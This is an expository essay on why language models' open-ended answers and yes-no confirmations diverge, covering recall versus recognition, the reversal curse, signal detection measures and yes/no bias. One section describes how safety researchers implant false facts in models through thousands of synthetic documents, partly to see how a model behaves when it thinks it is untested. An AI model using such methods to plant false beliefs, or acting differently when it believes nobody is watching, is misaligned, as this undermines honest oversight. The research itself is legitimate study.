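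Dorst and Mandelkern note that an earlier question can affect the answer to a later one. Someone who has just answered "Yale" will naturally say "yes" to "So, do you think he'll go to Yale?", probably because she still has all four schools in mind. Similarly, if a tester gives a language model the yes-no probe right after the open question in the same conversation, a "yes" may be an answer to the earlier question. Separate conversations avoid this, but they will also produce more of the harmless disagreements.

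Teague doesn't accept that people overlook the shift, since they are explicitly considering the questions it depends on. He offers no solution of his own.

His argument does show that guesses are a poor basis for further reasoning. Each of the four law schools has a probability below one half, so someone who crossed off every school she guessed Latif wouldn't attend would have none left. Elimination works if she learns that a school has been ruled out, or if she keeps track of the probabilities. But her credences remain coherent throughout, and "Yale" and "not Yale" can both come from a single set of probabilities, whatever we decide about the word "think".

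Mandelkern also raises the worry that the replies about Susie may simply reflect a mistake about probability. Windschitl and Wells (1998) provide some evidence on this in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*. They asked people to imagine holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle with five other players. The other players held 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 tickets in one version, and 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5 in the second. The chance of winning was 23.9 percent in both.

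Ninety-six people rated how likely they were to win on a verbal scale from "impossible" (0) to "certain" (10). The average was 6.1 when the rivals were evenly matched and 5.3 when one rival held 52 tickets. Another 96 people used a percentage scale and averaged 3.3 and 3.1 in the same two cases, where 3 stands for 30 percent. That difference wasn't statistically significant. Windschitl and Wells conclude that people know the probabilities well enough but that their feeling of certainty depends on how they compare with the strongest rival.

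This makes a simple arithmetic error a less likely explanation of the lottery replies. It also complicates Holguín's account a little, because these people were all asked about a single outcome, their own win, and the distribution of the rivals' tickets still affected their answers. People's judgments seem to involve comparison with rivals even when the question doesn't call for it.

### When several answers are right

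In the example so far, only one suspect could be guilty. Rodriguez and colleagues consider questions with several right answers, such as "What's an example of a noble gas?" There are seven noble gases, and some have more than one name ("helium" and "He"). An answerer may also be unsure which strings are right.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe this uncertainty with lists. A list *v* marks every possible reply as valid or invalid. One list might mark exactly the seven noble gases as valid, while another might add hydrogen. The answerer's belief is a probability *p(v)* for each list. The validator's probability for a reply *y* is the total probability of the lists on which *y* is valid:

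p_V(y) = sum of p(v) over all lists v that mark y as valid.

The generator also needs a habit of speech. Let *π(y | v)* be the chance that the answerer gives the reply *y* if she takes *v* to be the right list. She never gives a reply that she takes to be invalid, so this chance is zero whenever *v* marks *y* as invalid. Then

p_G(y) = sum of p(v) × π(y | v) over all lists v.

Only the lists that mark *y* as valid contribute to this sum. If we divide the sum by p_V(y), we get an average of π(y | v) over those lists, weighted by how probable each one is. Multiplying by p_V(y) again gives

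p_G(y) = p_V(y) × (expected chance of saying y, given that y is valid).

The generator score therefore mixes the answerer's credence that an answer is right with its tendency to say it. In the following invented example, the answerer is nearly certain that oganesson, a very rare artificial element, is a noble gas and that hydrogen isn't.

| Reply | Credence that it is valid | Expected chance of saying it, if valid | Chance of saying it |
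|---|---|---|---|
| Oganesson | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |
| Hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.008 |

In ten thousand replies, we'd expect her to say "hydrogen" about 80 times and "oganesson" about 19 times. Most of the rest would be familiar answers like "helium" and "neon". She is about four times as likely to say hydrogen, which is wrong, as oganesson, which is right, but in yes-no probes she would reject hydrogen and confirm oganesson. Although she is perfectly consistent, a tester who ranked her beliefs by the generator score would wrongly place hydrogen above oganesson.

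To remove the effect of habit, Rodriguez and colleagues imagine asking the same answerer for a *wrong* answer. Call her chance of replying *y* to this request p_G′(y). By the same steps as before, it equals 1 − p_V(y) times the expected chance of offering *y* as a wrong answer, given that it is invalid. Dividing one equation by the other gives their theorem, which holds whenever p_V(y) lies strictly between 0 and 1:

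p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = [p_G(y) / p_G′(y)] × r(y).

The left side is the odds that *y* is valid. The factor *r(y)* is the expected chance of answering *y* when it is invalid, divided by the expected chance of answering *y* when it is valid. If the two chances are equal, *r(y)* is 1.

With *r* equal to 1, the answerer in the example would offer oganesson as a wrong answer with probability 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, and hydrogen with probability 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.392. The ratio p_G/p_G′ is then 19 for oganesson and about 0.02 for hydrogen. These ratios are the odds for credences of 0.95 and 0.02, so oganesson ranks first again.

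This suggests a corrected generator score, log p_G(y) − log p_G′(y). Some experimenters have already used a version that takes less compute, subtracting the string's log probability when no question precedes it.

Rodriguez and colleagues assume that *r* is close to 1 and admit that they can't easily check this. Ranking the candidates for a single question only requires *r* to be about the same for all of them, since it would then shift every corrected score equally. But *r* may differ between candidates. A model asked for a wrong example of a noble gas may give an absurd answer rather than a plausible mistake like hydrogen, which would make *r* small for hydrogen in particular. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that developers don't focus on teaching models to give wrong answers on request.

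Correcting the score can raise the correlation between generator and validator scores in real models, even before any training on the corrected score. On a task that asks for examples of categories such as furniture, the correlation for a small Gemma model from Google rose from 0.32 to 0.50 with the correction that needs less compute, and to 0.48 with the one that requests a wrong answer. On a programming task with a larger Gemma model, the lower-compute correction reduced the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, while requesting a wrong answer raised it slightly, to 0.39.

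So habits of speech explain part of the gap between what models say and what they confirm. But with a correlation of 0.5, one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of the rest could come from the crudeness of the correction and some from real inconsistency in the models, but the correlations can't show how much comes from each.

In this model, p_G(y) also can't exceed p_V(y), because an expected chance can't exceed 1. When a question has one right answer with one name, the two are equal, and the detective would name Ann in 45 percent of her replies. If the detective always names her most likely suspect, she exceeds this limit without being incoherent, because she isn't choosing names at random in proportion to her credences. A low temperature similarly makes a language model give its most likely answer more often. If a language model gives an answer to an open-ended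 question 90 percent of the time but says "yes" to it with a probability of only 0.45, a tester should check the sampling settings before concluding that the model contradicts itself.

### What would be incoherent

Some combinations of replies can't come from one set of credences under any of these rules. Two mutually exclusive answers can't both have a credence above one half. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France and "yes" again when asked whether Lyon is, either its credences are incoherent or it answers "yes" at a credence of one half or less.

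If "no" means "probably not", it would also be incoherent to answer "no" about a unique answer while giving it a credence above one half. To show this, a tester needs a separate measure of the credence. The frequency of the open answer isn't a reliable measure, since the detective names Ann every time at a credence of 0.45. Asking the model for a probability would give better evidence, though such figures vary from one request to the next.

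Another test is to add up the probabilities, which must total 1 if the candidates exclude one another and cover every possibility. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that Ann is guilty, 0.5 that Ben is and 0.3 that Cal is. Someone who bought a ticket on each suspect at those prices in dollars, with each ticket paying $1 if that suspect is guilty, would spend $1.50 and get back $1 whoever did it. If the list might be incomplete, the probabilities can add up to less than 1, but still not more.

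The test works only if the probability of "yes" expresses a credence. The detective with the threshold of one half answers a firm "no" about each of the three suspects, so her probabilities of "yes" add up to 0, although her credences add up to 1. Before treating a total other than 1 as incoherence, a tester needs some evidence that the model's probability of "yes" rises gradually with its credence.

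*Beyond Calibration* (2026) sets up a test of this kind for Jev, a system that returns decisions together with probabilities. Each item has three labels, and every question repeats their definitions and states that exactly one applies. Each item comes with three yes-no questions per label and one multiple-choice question covering all three labels. The probability of "yes" for a label should equal its probability in the multiple-choice question. The probabilities of "yes" for "it applies" and "it doesn't apply" should add up to 1.

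Identical requests to Jev return slightly different answers, so the average size of the error would be above zero even if the system were coherent on average. The signed average shows the direction of the error, and is positive when the system gives too much probability to "yes". Some labels are already negative, so negating them produces a double negative such as "not contradiction", which a model may misread as the opposite label. The sum could then be wrong because of the wording rather than the probabilities.

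*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) checks a different identity, using 50 narrow labels grouped into six broad categories. A system first chooses among all 50 labels, then chooses again within each category, assuming the input belongs there. In one case Jev gave 0.82 to "distance", one of the numeric labels. If all the numeric labels together had received 0.90, for example, then "distance" should get 0.82 / 0.90, or about 0.91, when Jev is told to assume the input is numeric.

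Both tests give the system a complete list of labels, so a failure can't be explained by the need to recall an answer or to choose between a common name and a rare one. Because the tests leave out these steps, a system could pass both and still give an answer to an open question that it would reject in a yes-no probe.

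## Confirming an answer the model cannot produce

GPT 5.4 confirmed correct basketball scores much more often than it produced them, and the detective's rules for answering can't explain why. A likely reason is that the model has to recall the answer to an open question, while a yes-no probe includes it in the prompt.

People often fail to remember an actor's name but recognize it as soon as a friend says it. Psychologists distinguish *recall*, which is producing an answer unaided, from *recognition*, which is confirming or picking out an answer that someone else supplies. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the way language models work may widen the gap between the two. A model confirms an answer by choosing between two short words, but to produce one it has to choose a whole sequence of tokens from its full vocabulary, and each choice can go wrong.

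A yes-no probe also gives the model more information than an open-ended question does. Suppose a model has read that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The open-ended question "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" contains only the club's name, so the model has to recall the band. The yes-no question "Did Oasis play its first gig at the Boardwalk?" contains both names, so the model only has to judge whether they belong together.

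### Stored facts that open questions miss

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tries to separate the two cases. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist Bobby Paterson. A *direct* question gives the one the article mentions first (here the band) and asks for the other. A *reverse* question gives the bassist and asks for the band.

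Thirteen models each answered ten questions about every fact, eight times per question, and another model graded the replies. A model passes a question if more than half of its replies are correct, excluding the few that the grader couldn't judge.

By their definition, a model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks. Both tasks give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. In one, the model continues the text, and in the other, it answers a question about what comes next. The model probably saw the article during training, so these tasks recreate the conditions under which it learned the fact. A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four open questions asked without the article, two direct and two reverse. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

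The strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But when they had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model failed to encode 85 percent of the facts and the largest 23 percent. Failures of recall made up a greater share of the larger models' errors.

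These definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a model needs to pass only one question out of two to encode a fact, but four out of four to know it. A model that passed each question independently with probability 0.9 would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66 percent, even though every question was equally hard. Passes on the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so the real effect should be smaller. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded. It couldn't reliably produce the remaining sixth or so in reply to a direct question, and a sixth is probably a fairer estimate than a third of what open questions miss.

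A model may also use the opening of an article to infer a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that seemed hard to guess from the text, but a hundred words about a Scottish band still narrow down who its bassist might be.

Failures of recall were much more common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

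A model that fails to recall a stored fact may still confirm an answer it didn't name. This is the opposite of the disagreement predicted in the previous section, in which an answerer names her best guess and then refuses to confirm it. Both should happen mostly with obscure facts. They can partly cancel out in the overall accuracy of the two methods, so a tester has to compare the replies fact by fact to see them.

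### The reversal curse

In 2024 Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer the question "What is B?" For example, a model might learn that Love and Money's bassist was Bobby Paterson but be unable to name Paterson's band. This failure became known as the *reversal curse*. Researchers often took it to mean that models store the link between A and B in only one direction, and several proposed changes to training to fix it.

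Calderon and colleagues found the same weakness in current models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts on direct questions but only 74 percent on reverse ones, and 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. When the questions came with four options, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them.

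A simpler explanation is that the multiple-choice question about Paterson lists Love and Money among the options, so a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Paterson, which is the direction it learned. The result shows that seeing the answer removes the disadvantage of a reverse question, but not that the link runs both ways, since a model that stored it in only one direction could also pass this test.

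This evidence covers only multiple choice questions. A model that picks Love and Money from a list might still say "yes" when asked about Deacon Blue alone. Since a yes-no probe also names both the band and the bassist, we expect it to avoid the reversal curse too, but Calderon and colleagues didn't test that format.

### What thinking recovers

Models can often recall more facts if they write intermediate text before answering, which Calderon and colleagues call *thinking*. Thinking let models trained to do it recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The strongest models still failed on 11 to 12 percent of all facts.

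Thinking helped most where direct recall was worst. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts, compared with 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between the two question types from about 9 points to 2.

Thinking helps, which is odd because knowing who played bass in a band takes no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make a model's replies more varied, so that it hits on the right answer more often by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. Or it might bring up related material that helps the model retrieve the fact itself, much as people remember a name by thinking about where they heard it.

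More varied replies would give a model more lucky successes but wouldn't make it reliably right. The models trained to think became more reliable, so luck can't be the main explanation for their improvement. Luck better explains the results of the Gemma models, which hadn't had this training and were only told to reason step by step. They got more questions right at least once, but fewer right consistently.

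Telling inference from retrieval is harder. Thinking recovered at most 20 percent of the facts that a model hadn't encoded, as we'd expect if thinking mainly helps retrieval. But Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never encoded a fact about Oasis probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it, so inference could fail on the same facts. They favor retrieval as the explanation because the facts are simple enough not to need a chain of inferences.

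This doesn't fit easily with Davidson and colleagues' finding that giving GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models more reasoning effort barely changed their accuracy on open questions. One possible explanation is that the tests used share prices, basketball scores, chart positions and lottery numbers, and a number like 104–97 has few associations that could help a model recall it. Another is that most of the benefit comes from the first few steps of thinking. Calderon and colleagues compared no thinking with the normal amount, while Davidson and colleagues compared different amounts. Neither study tested either explanation.

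### Supplying the first token

A tester can show the model a small part of the answer, rather than none of it, as in an open question, or all of it, as in a yes-no probe. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. The idea comes from research on people with a word on the tip of their tongue, who often recall it when they hear its first sound.

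On three sets of English trivia questions, this one token corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors. Sok and colleagues counted only answers of two or more tokens, since otherwise the cue would have been the whole answer. For all but the three weakest models, the share was between 40 and 50 percent, regardless of model size. A random token made the models less accurate. In further tests on Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token also reduced accuracy, while a general opening phrase that did not hint at the answer made no difference.

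But a correct first token also gives a model information. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris if told that it starts with P. Results from other languages suggest that this information affects the gains. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest, even though the models answered Russian questions relatively well without help.

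To check whether the cue was only a hint, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. For each question, they gave the model either the first token of the correct answer or the first token of the other question's answer. They compared cases in which the model had previously given the two tokens about equal probability and the correct one wasn't among its top choices. If the cue were only a hint, the model should be equally confident completing either answer, such as "Paris" or "London". The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

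So the models had some information about the right answer, but often not much. In at least a third of cases, they were no more confident after the correct token than after the wrong one. They also abandoned their original answer about equally often after either token. With Llama 3.1 8B, Sok and colleagues tried 36 first characters and used the model's own scores to pick the best completion. This helped little, because the model usually gave its original wrong answer the highest score.

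Sok and colleagues describe their models as recognizing correct starts, by which they mean that a model completes one start more confidently than another. They didn't ask the models whether the finished answer was right. A model might complete "Paris" confidently and then output "no" when asked whether Paris hosted the games. The study is good evidence that open questions miss things a model has partly stored, but it doesn't show that yes-no probes would detect them.

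### How the gap opens and closes during training

Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models knows how often a given fact appeared in those models' training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts on topics such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact, then fine-tuned eight open models on these sentences, meaning they trained the models further after their main training had finished. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

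After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models an open question ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari?"), a yes-no probe with the right answer, and a yes-no probe with a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training data. They averaged the models' scores on the two yes-no probes, so a model that guessed, or always said "yes", would score 50 percent.

All the models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. At one stage, a model's judgments were well above chance while it could answer almost none of the open questions. This generation-verification gap shrank during training and nearly closed for most models, but the smaller Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. Training progress is usually measured by how well a model predicts the next token of its training sentences. That measure improved steadily and did not reveal the gap.

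Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts and tested how well they retained the invented ones. Accuracy on open questions fell sharply, while accuracy on yes-no judgments fell more slowly and settled at a higher level. The judgments held up best in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A tester who uses open questions will therefore detect a fact later in training than one who uses yes-no probes, and will stop detecting it sooner when the model trains on unrelated facts.

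#### When the model only stops answering properly

A model's score on open questions can collapse without a loss of recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice medical questions and then tested their general knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65 to 44 percent on TriviaQA, an open-question trivia test, but rose slightly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Chen and colleagues point out that these results don't yet show that the model could still recognize facts it had stopped producing, because the two tests cover different facts.

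They therefore tested the same TriviaQA facts as open questions and as multiple-choice questions. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the open questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8 percent, while accuracy on the multiple-choice versions hardly changed. The first token of the correct answer also remained near the top of the model's predictions. This is the right comparison, and it seems to show that fine-tuning damaged recall but left recognition intact.

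But Chen and colleagues also looked at 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning. In 77.3 percent of these, the reply was too long or in the wrong format. They had marked replies by exact match, which accepts only the expected answer with nothing added, so a model that gave the right name and then explained it got no credit. When they showed the model four sample questions with short answers, it got 90 percent of the 300 right. Most of the apparent loss of recall was therefore a change in how the model wrote its answers, which fits its medical training, where it had learned to choose an option and then explain the choice.

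Multiple-choice scores can also fall. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 65 to 49 percent on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

This objection applies less to the results of Davidson and colleagues, because they had another model mark the replies instead of requiring an exact match. They also trained their models on plain sentences, which are less likely to teach a model to give long explanations. Still, anyone who finds that a model can confirm an answer but not produce it should read some of the failed replies before attributing the failures to its memory.

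#### The same pattern in current models

Davidson and colleagues looked for a gap between judging and producing answers in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They tested the models on share prices, which get a lot of internet coverage, basketball scores, which get less, and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. The events dated from 2002 to 2024, and the researchers assumed that coverage had grown over time. For the most obscure events, the models could neither produce nor judge answers. For somewhat better-covered events, they could judge answers but not produce them. For the best-covered events they could do both, but they could not do both for lottery numbers from any year.

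This matches the order in which the small models learned the invented facts, but the evidence is weaker because Davidson and colleagues couldn't measure how often the facts appeared in the training data and instead inferred coverage from topic and year. Some of the gap in the smallest GPT 5.4 model is also unrelated to memory, because the model refused most open questions on the less-covered topics but still answered yes-no probes about the same facts. Its developer probably trained it to decline questions it would get wrong, and that training doesn't seem to have carried over to yes-no probes.

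### Two people disagree about a score

To show what the gap means in practice, Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of a 2013 basketball game, and that Alice is right. They ask GPT 5.4 about each score in turn. Multiplying the rates at which it accepts correct scores and rejects wrong ones gives the chance of each outcome.

| | Rejects Bob's score (0.88) | Accepts Bob's score (0.12) |
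|---|---|---|
| Accepts Alice's score (0.80) | Alice wins: 70.4% | Both accepted: 9.6% |
| Rejects Alice's score (0.20) | Neither accepted: 17.6% | Bob wins: 2.4% |

Davidson and colleagues give the same figures, rounding 70.4 to 70 and 9.6 to 10. When the model's answers support exactly one side of a dispute, that side is almost always Alice's. But in more than a quarter of disputes, its answers support both sides or neither.

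Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two replies are independent, meaning that the model is equally likely to accept Bob's score whether or not it accepts Alice's. This assumption may well be false. If the model remembers a game clearly, it will tend to get both replies right. If it tends to answer "yes" to any score for some games, it will tend to accept both scores for those games. Without the assumption, the rates of 0.80 and 0.88 are consistent with Alice winning 68 to 80 percent of the disputes and Bob winning 0 to 12 percent.

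We can get a more realistic estimate by using the open question. Suppose the model judges both scores correctly in the half of games where it can produce the right one. To match its overall acceptance rates, it must accept the right score in 60 percent of the remaining games and a wrong one in 24 percent. If its replies are independent in those games, Alice wins 73 percent of all disputes, Bob wins 5 percent, the model accepts both scores in 7 percent, and it accepts neither in 15 percent.

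On these assumptions, the model accepts the right score much more often than a wrong one, even for games whose score it can't produce. A general leaning towards "yes" would raise both rates, so it couldn't explain the difference. But the model may not remember the exact score in these cases. If it remembers only who won, it may accept the right score just because that score is consistent with the winner it remembers.

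### Confirming both the old answer and the new one

To test how models learn updated facts, Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on the same sentences with a different answer. The models then answered open questions with the new answer and almost never the old one, but they confirmed both answers in yes-no probes. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

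This can happen because the new training sentences gave the new answer without stating that the old one was wrong, so nothing taught the models to reject the old one. News reports usually leave this out too. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may not mention that the previous one no longer runs it.

Open questions alone would suggest that the models had completely replaced the old answers with the new ones, while using only yes-no probes about the old answers would suggest that they had learned nothing. If the old and new answers exclude each other, no coherent answerer that says "yes" only when it assigns a probability above one half could give these replies. But not all the invented facts exclude the old answers. A disease can have two cures, for example, so a model that confirms both may be consistent. The open question asks for "the cure", which suggests that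 there is only one, but a yes-no probe needn't suggest this. Separate results for facts that can have only one answer would be useful.

Davidson and colleagues also looked for double confirmation in current models, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs in the United States in which only one song can hold each position. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week, when it had held that position up to five weeks earlier or later. The models wrongly answered "yes" more often for these songs than for a random song from the top ten, and most often when the song had held the position just one week earlier or later.

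This looks like the double confirmation in the small models, but it may have a different cause. If a model accepts old answers because it never learned that they were out of date, it should accept songs from earlier weeks more often than songs from later ones. GPT 5.4 showed this bias. Gemini 3 Flash's errors were about equal in both directions, which suggests that it had learned the song and its position but only an approximate date.

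### Facts implanted by fine-tuning

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for instance to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. They use several tests to check whether the model really believes the claim or only repeats it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they generated about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true, and fine-tuned the model on them together with ordinary web text.

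One of these facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual figure is 350. Slocum and colleagues asked the model open questions about baking, had it write software for an oven, and asked it to estimate quantities that depend indirectly on the temperature. They also told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, had a second model argue with it, and asked it to find the error in a text that contained the false claim. Facts that were at least somewhat plausible mostly survived these tests. They held up much better than facts stated only in the prompt, which the model would use in its work but often gave up when challenged.

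For less plausible facts, the result depended on the test. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square) used the cube when it had to produce answers to physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text containing this claim and asked what was false in it, the model could identify the claim.

In the invented-fact experiments, too, the small models gave only the newer answer to open questions but accepted the older one when shown it. They also accepted the newer answer when shown it, whereas the gravity model could reject its newer answer. The gravity model had presumably read about the true law of gravity many times before fine-tuning, while the small models had read only a few sentences about each invented fact.

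The gravity result isn't a clean comparison of yes-no probes with open questions, because asking what is false in a text implies that something is. A model that fully believed the cube law might still pick it as the most doubtful claim. A neutral question, "Does gravity weaken with the cube of distance?", would avoid this problem, but Slocum and colleagues don't compare such a question with the open one in their main experiments. They also examined the model's internal activity, a method discussed later.

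A follow-up study shows why even a neutral yes-no probe would need a control. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to treat any fact placed between special markers in its prompt as prior knowledge. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the model acted on the marked fact 86 percent of the time without mentioning the prompt, compared with 9 percent for the original model. It did less well when a question assumed the true fact or when a user repeatedly challenged its answer.

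Sutradhar and Roger compared this model with others that had each learned one false fact through fine-tuning, as in the earlier study. To test whether the training had affected the models' general ability to tell what exists, they asked whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability each model gave to the word "real". The things were either real, well-known from fiction, such as Hogwarts, or made up for the test. The single model could still tell real things from fictional ones almost as well as the original, while the models that had each learned one false fact had become worse at it.

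If such a model answers "yes" when asked about the fact it was trained on, it may believe that fact, or it may have become more likely to accept false claims in general. A tester can check by also asking about false claims that were not part of the training. If the model accepts those just as often, its "yes" is weak evidence that it believes the implanted fact.

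## Giving the right answer openly and the wrong yes or no

GPT 5.4 confirmed basketball scores that it couldn't produce, but a model can also answer an open question correctly and then say "no" when shown the same answer. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) turned short-answer questions into yes-no probes by adding a candidate answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Llama 3 8B produced the right answer 59 percent of the time but confirmed it only 56 percent of the time.

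The detective with three suspects could also answer this way. With a credence of 0.45 that Ann did it, she names Ann when asked who did it but says no when asked whether Ann did it. Two other causes are unrelated to credences. A model may favor "yes" or "no" regardless of the candidate. Some yes-no questions also require a small inference that the open question doesn't, and the model may fail to make it.

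### Separating a leaning from a lack of knowledge

Suppose a tester shows a model a mix of right and wrong candidates. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of right candidates it accepts, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of wrong ones it accepts. Psychologists combine the two rates using signal detection theory. They assume that each candidate gives the answerer some amount of evidence, and that the amounts for right and wrong candidates follow two bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for the right ones. They also assume that the answerer says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a fixed point.

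*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the fixed point relative to the midpoint between the peaks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the usual estimates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A positive c means the model leans towards "no", and a negative c means it leans towards "yes". Two invented models show why both numbers are needed.

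| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

The two models tell right from wrong equally well, but A leans toward yes and B leans equally toward no. A tester who showed them only right candidates would conclude that A knows 90 percent of the facts and B only 60 percent. If the tester showed them only wrong candidates, the scores would be reversed.

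We can convert these leanings into the thresholds for "yes" discussed earlier. If half the candidates are right, the theory implies that a model says "yes" when the odds in favour of the candidate exceed e raised to the power c × d′. Model A therefore says "yes" at any credence above 0.31 and Model B only above 0.69, and neither is incoherent.

GPT 5.4's rates for the basketball scores, 0.80 and 0.12, give a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.17, a slight bias towards "no".

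If the theory fits language models, making a model more likely to answer "yes" should change the criterion, c, but not the sensitivity, d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) found this to be roughly true. In the 14 comparisons where no rate was near its limit, attempts to shift this tendency reliably changed the criterion every time and the sensitivity only 3 times. Across all 72 comparisons, d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

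The z-score is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which uses the same formulas to study refusals of unsafe requests, applies the standard log-linear correction to avoid this. The correction adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of questions, so 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 out of 51, or 0.99.

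Leaning toward "no" can also be sensible if the answerer knows that most of the candidate answers are wrong. But models don't adjust to this information very accurately. In *Represented but misread*, the base models, which had learned only to predict text, shifted their answers too little when told how common each answer was. Further training made two of them shift too much.

A positive c can also arise without a preference for "no". The theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees, but a model might instead work out its own answer and say "yes" only if the candidate matches. Suppose its own answer is right 80 percent of the time, and its wrong answers match the tester's wrong candidate 20 percent of the time. Then H is 0.80, F is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and c is 0.45, although the model has no preference for either word. Llama's result on MuSiQue looks rather like this. Llama confirmed the right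 answer almost exactly as often as it produced it, and its reported accuracy and precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) imply that it accepted about 10 percent of wrong candidates.

### Which way do models lean?

People answering yes-no questions tend to say "yes" whatever the truth. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 models with public weights for this bias, using two sets of general-knowledge questions. Many of the models favored "yes" or "no", but their biases varied greatly and didn't resemble the human one. Their follow-up, *RBCorr* (2026), tested 12 models on about 6,600 questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", with "yes" correct for half of them and "no" for the other half. All the models were moderately biased towards "no". The bias was generally weaker in larger models than in smaller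 ones, and in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

Daniel Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* also found more "no" answers in English when a choice between two options was reworded as a yes-no question about the first option. The same change shifted GPT-4o's answers towards "yes" in German and towards "no" in Polish, while the other models showed no clear pattern in those languages.

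Braun concludes that in English the models prefer the word "no" regardless of its meaning. His evidence is that they also often said "no" to "Do you disagree that ...?", where "no" accepts the first option. But he compares the number of these "no" answers with the number of times the models chose the *second* option under neutral wording, when the right comparison is with the number of times they chose the first. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394, so if it were consistent, it would have said "no" to the "disagree" question 2,129 times. It said "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than they would have if they were consistent.

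Both wordings therefore moved all five models away from the first option, even though this took a "no" under one wording and a "yes" under the other. Perhaps the models are reluctant to endorse whatever claim the question names. Or the neutral question may have made the first option look more popular than it was by listing it before the other.

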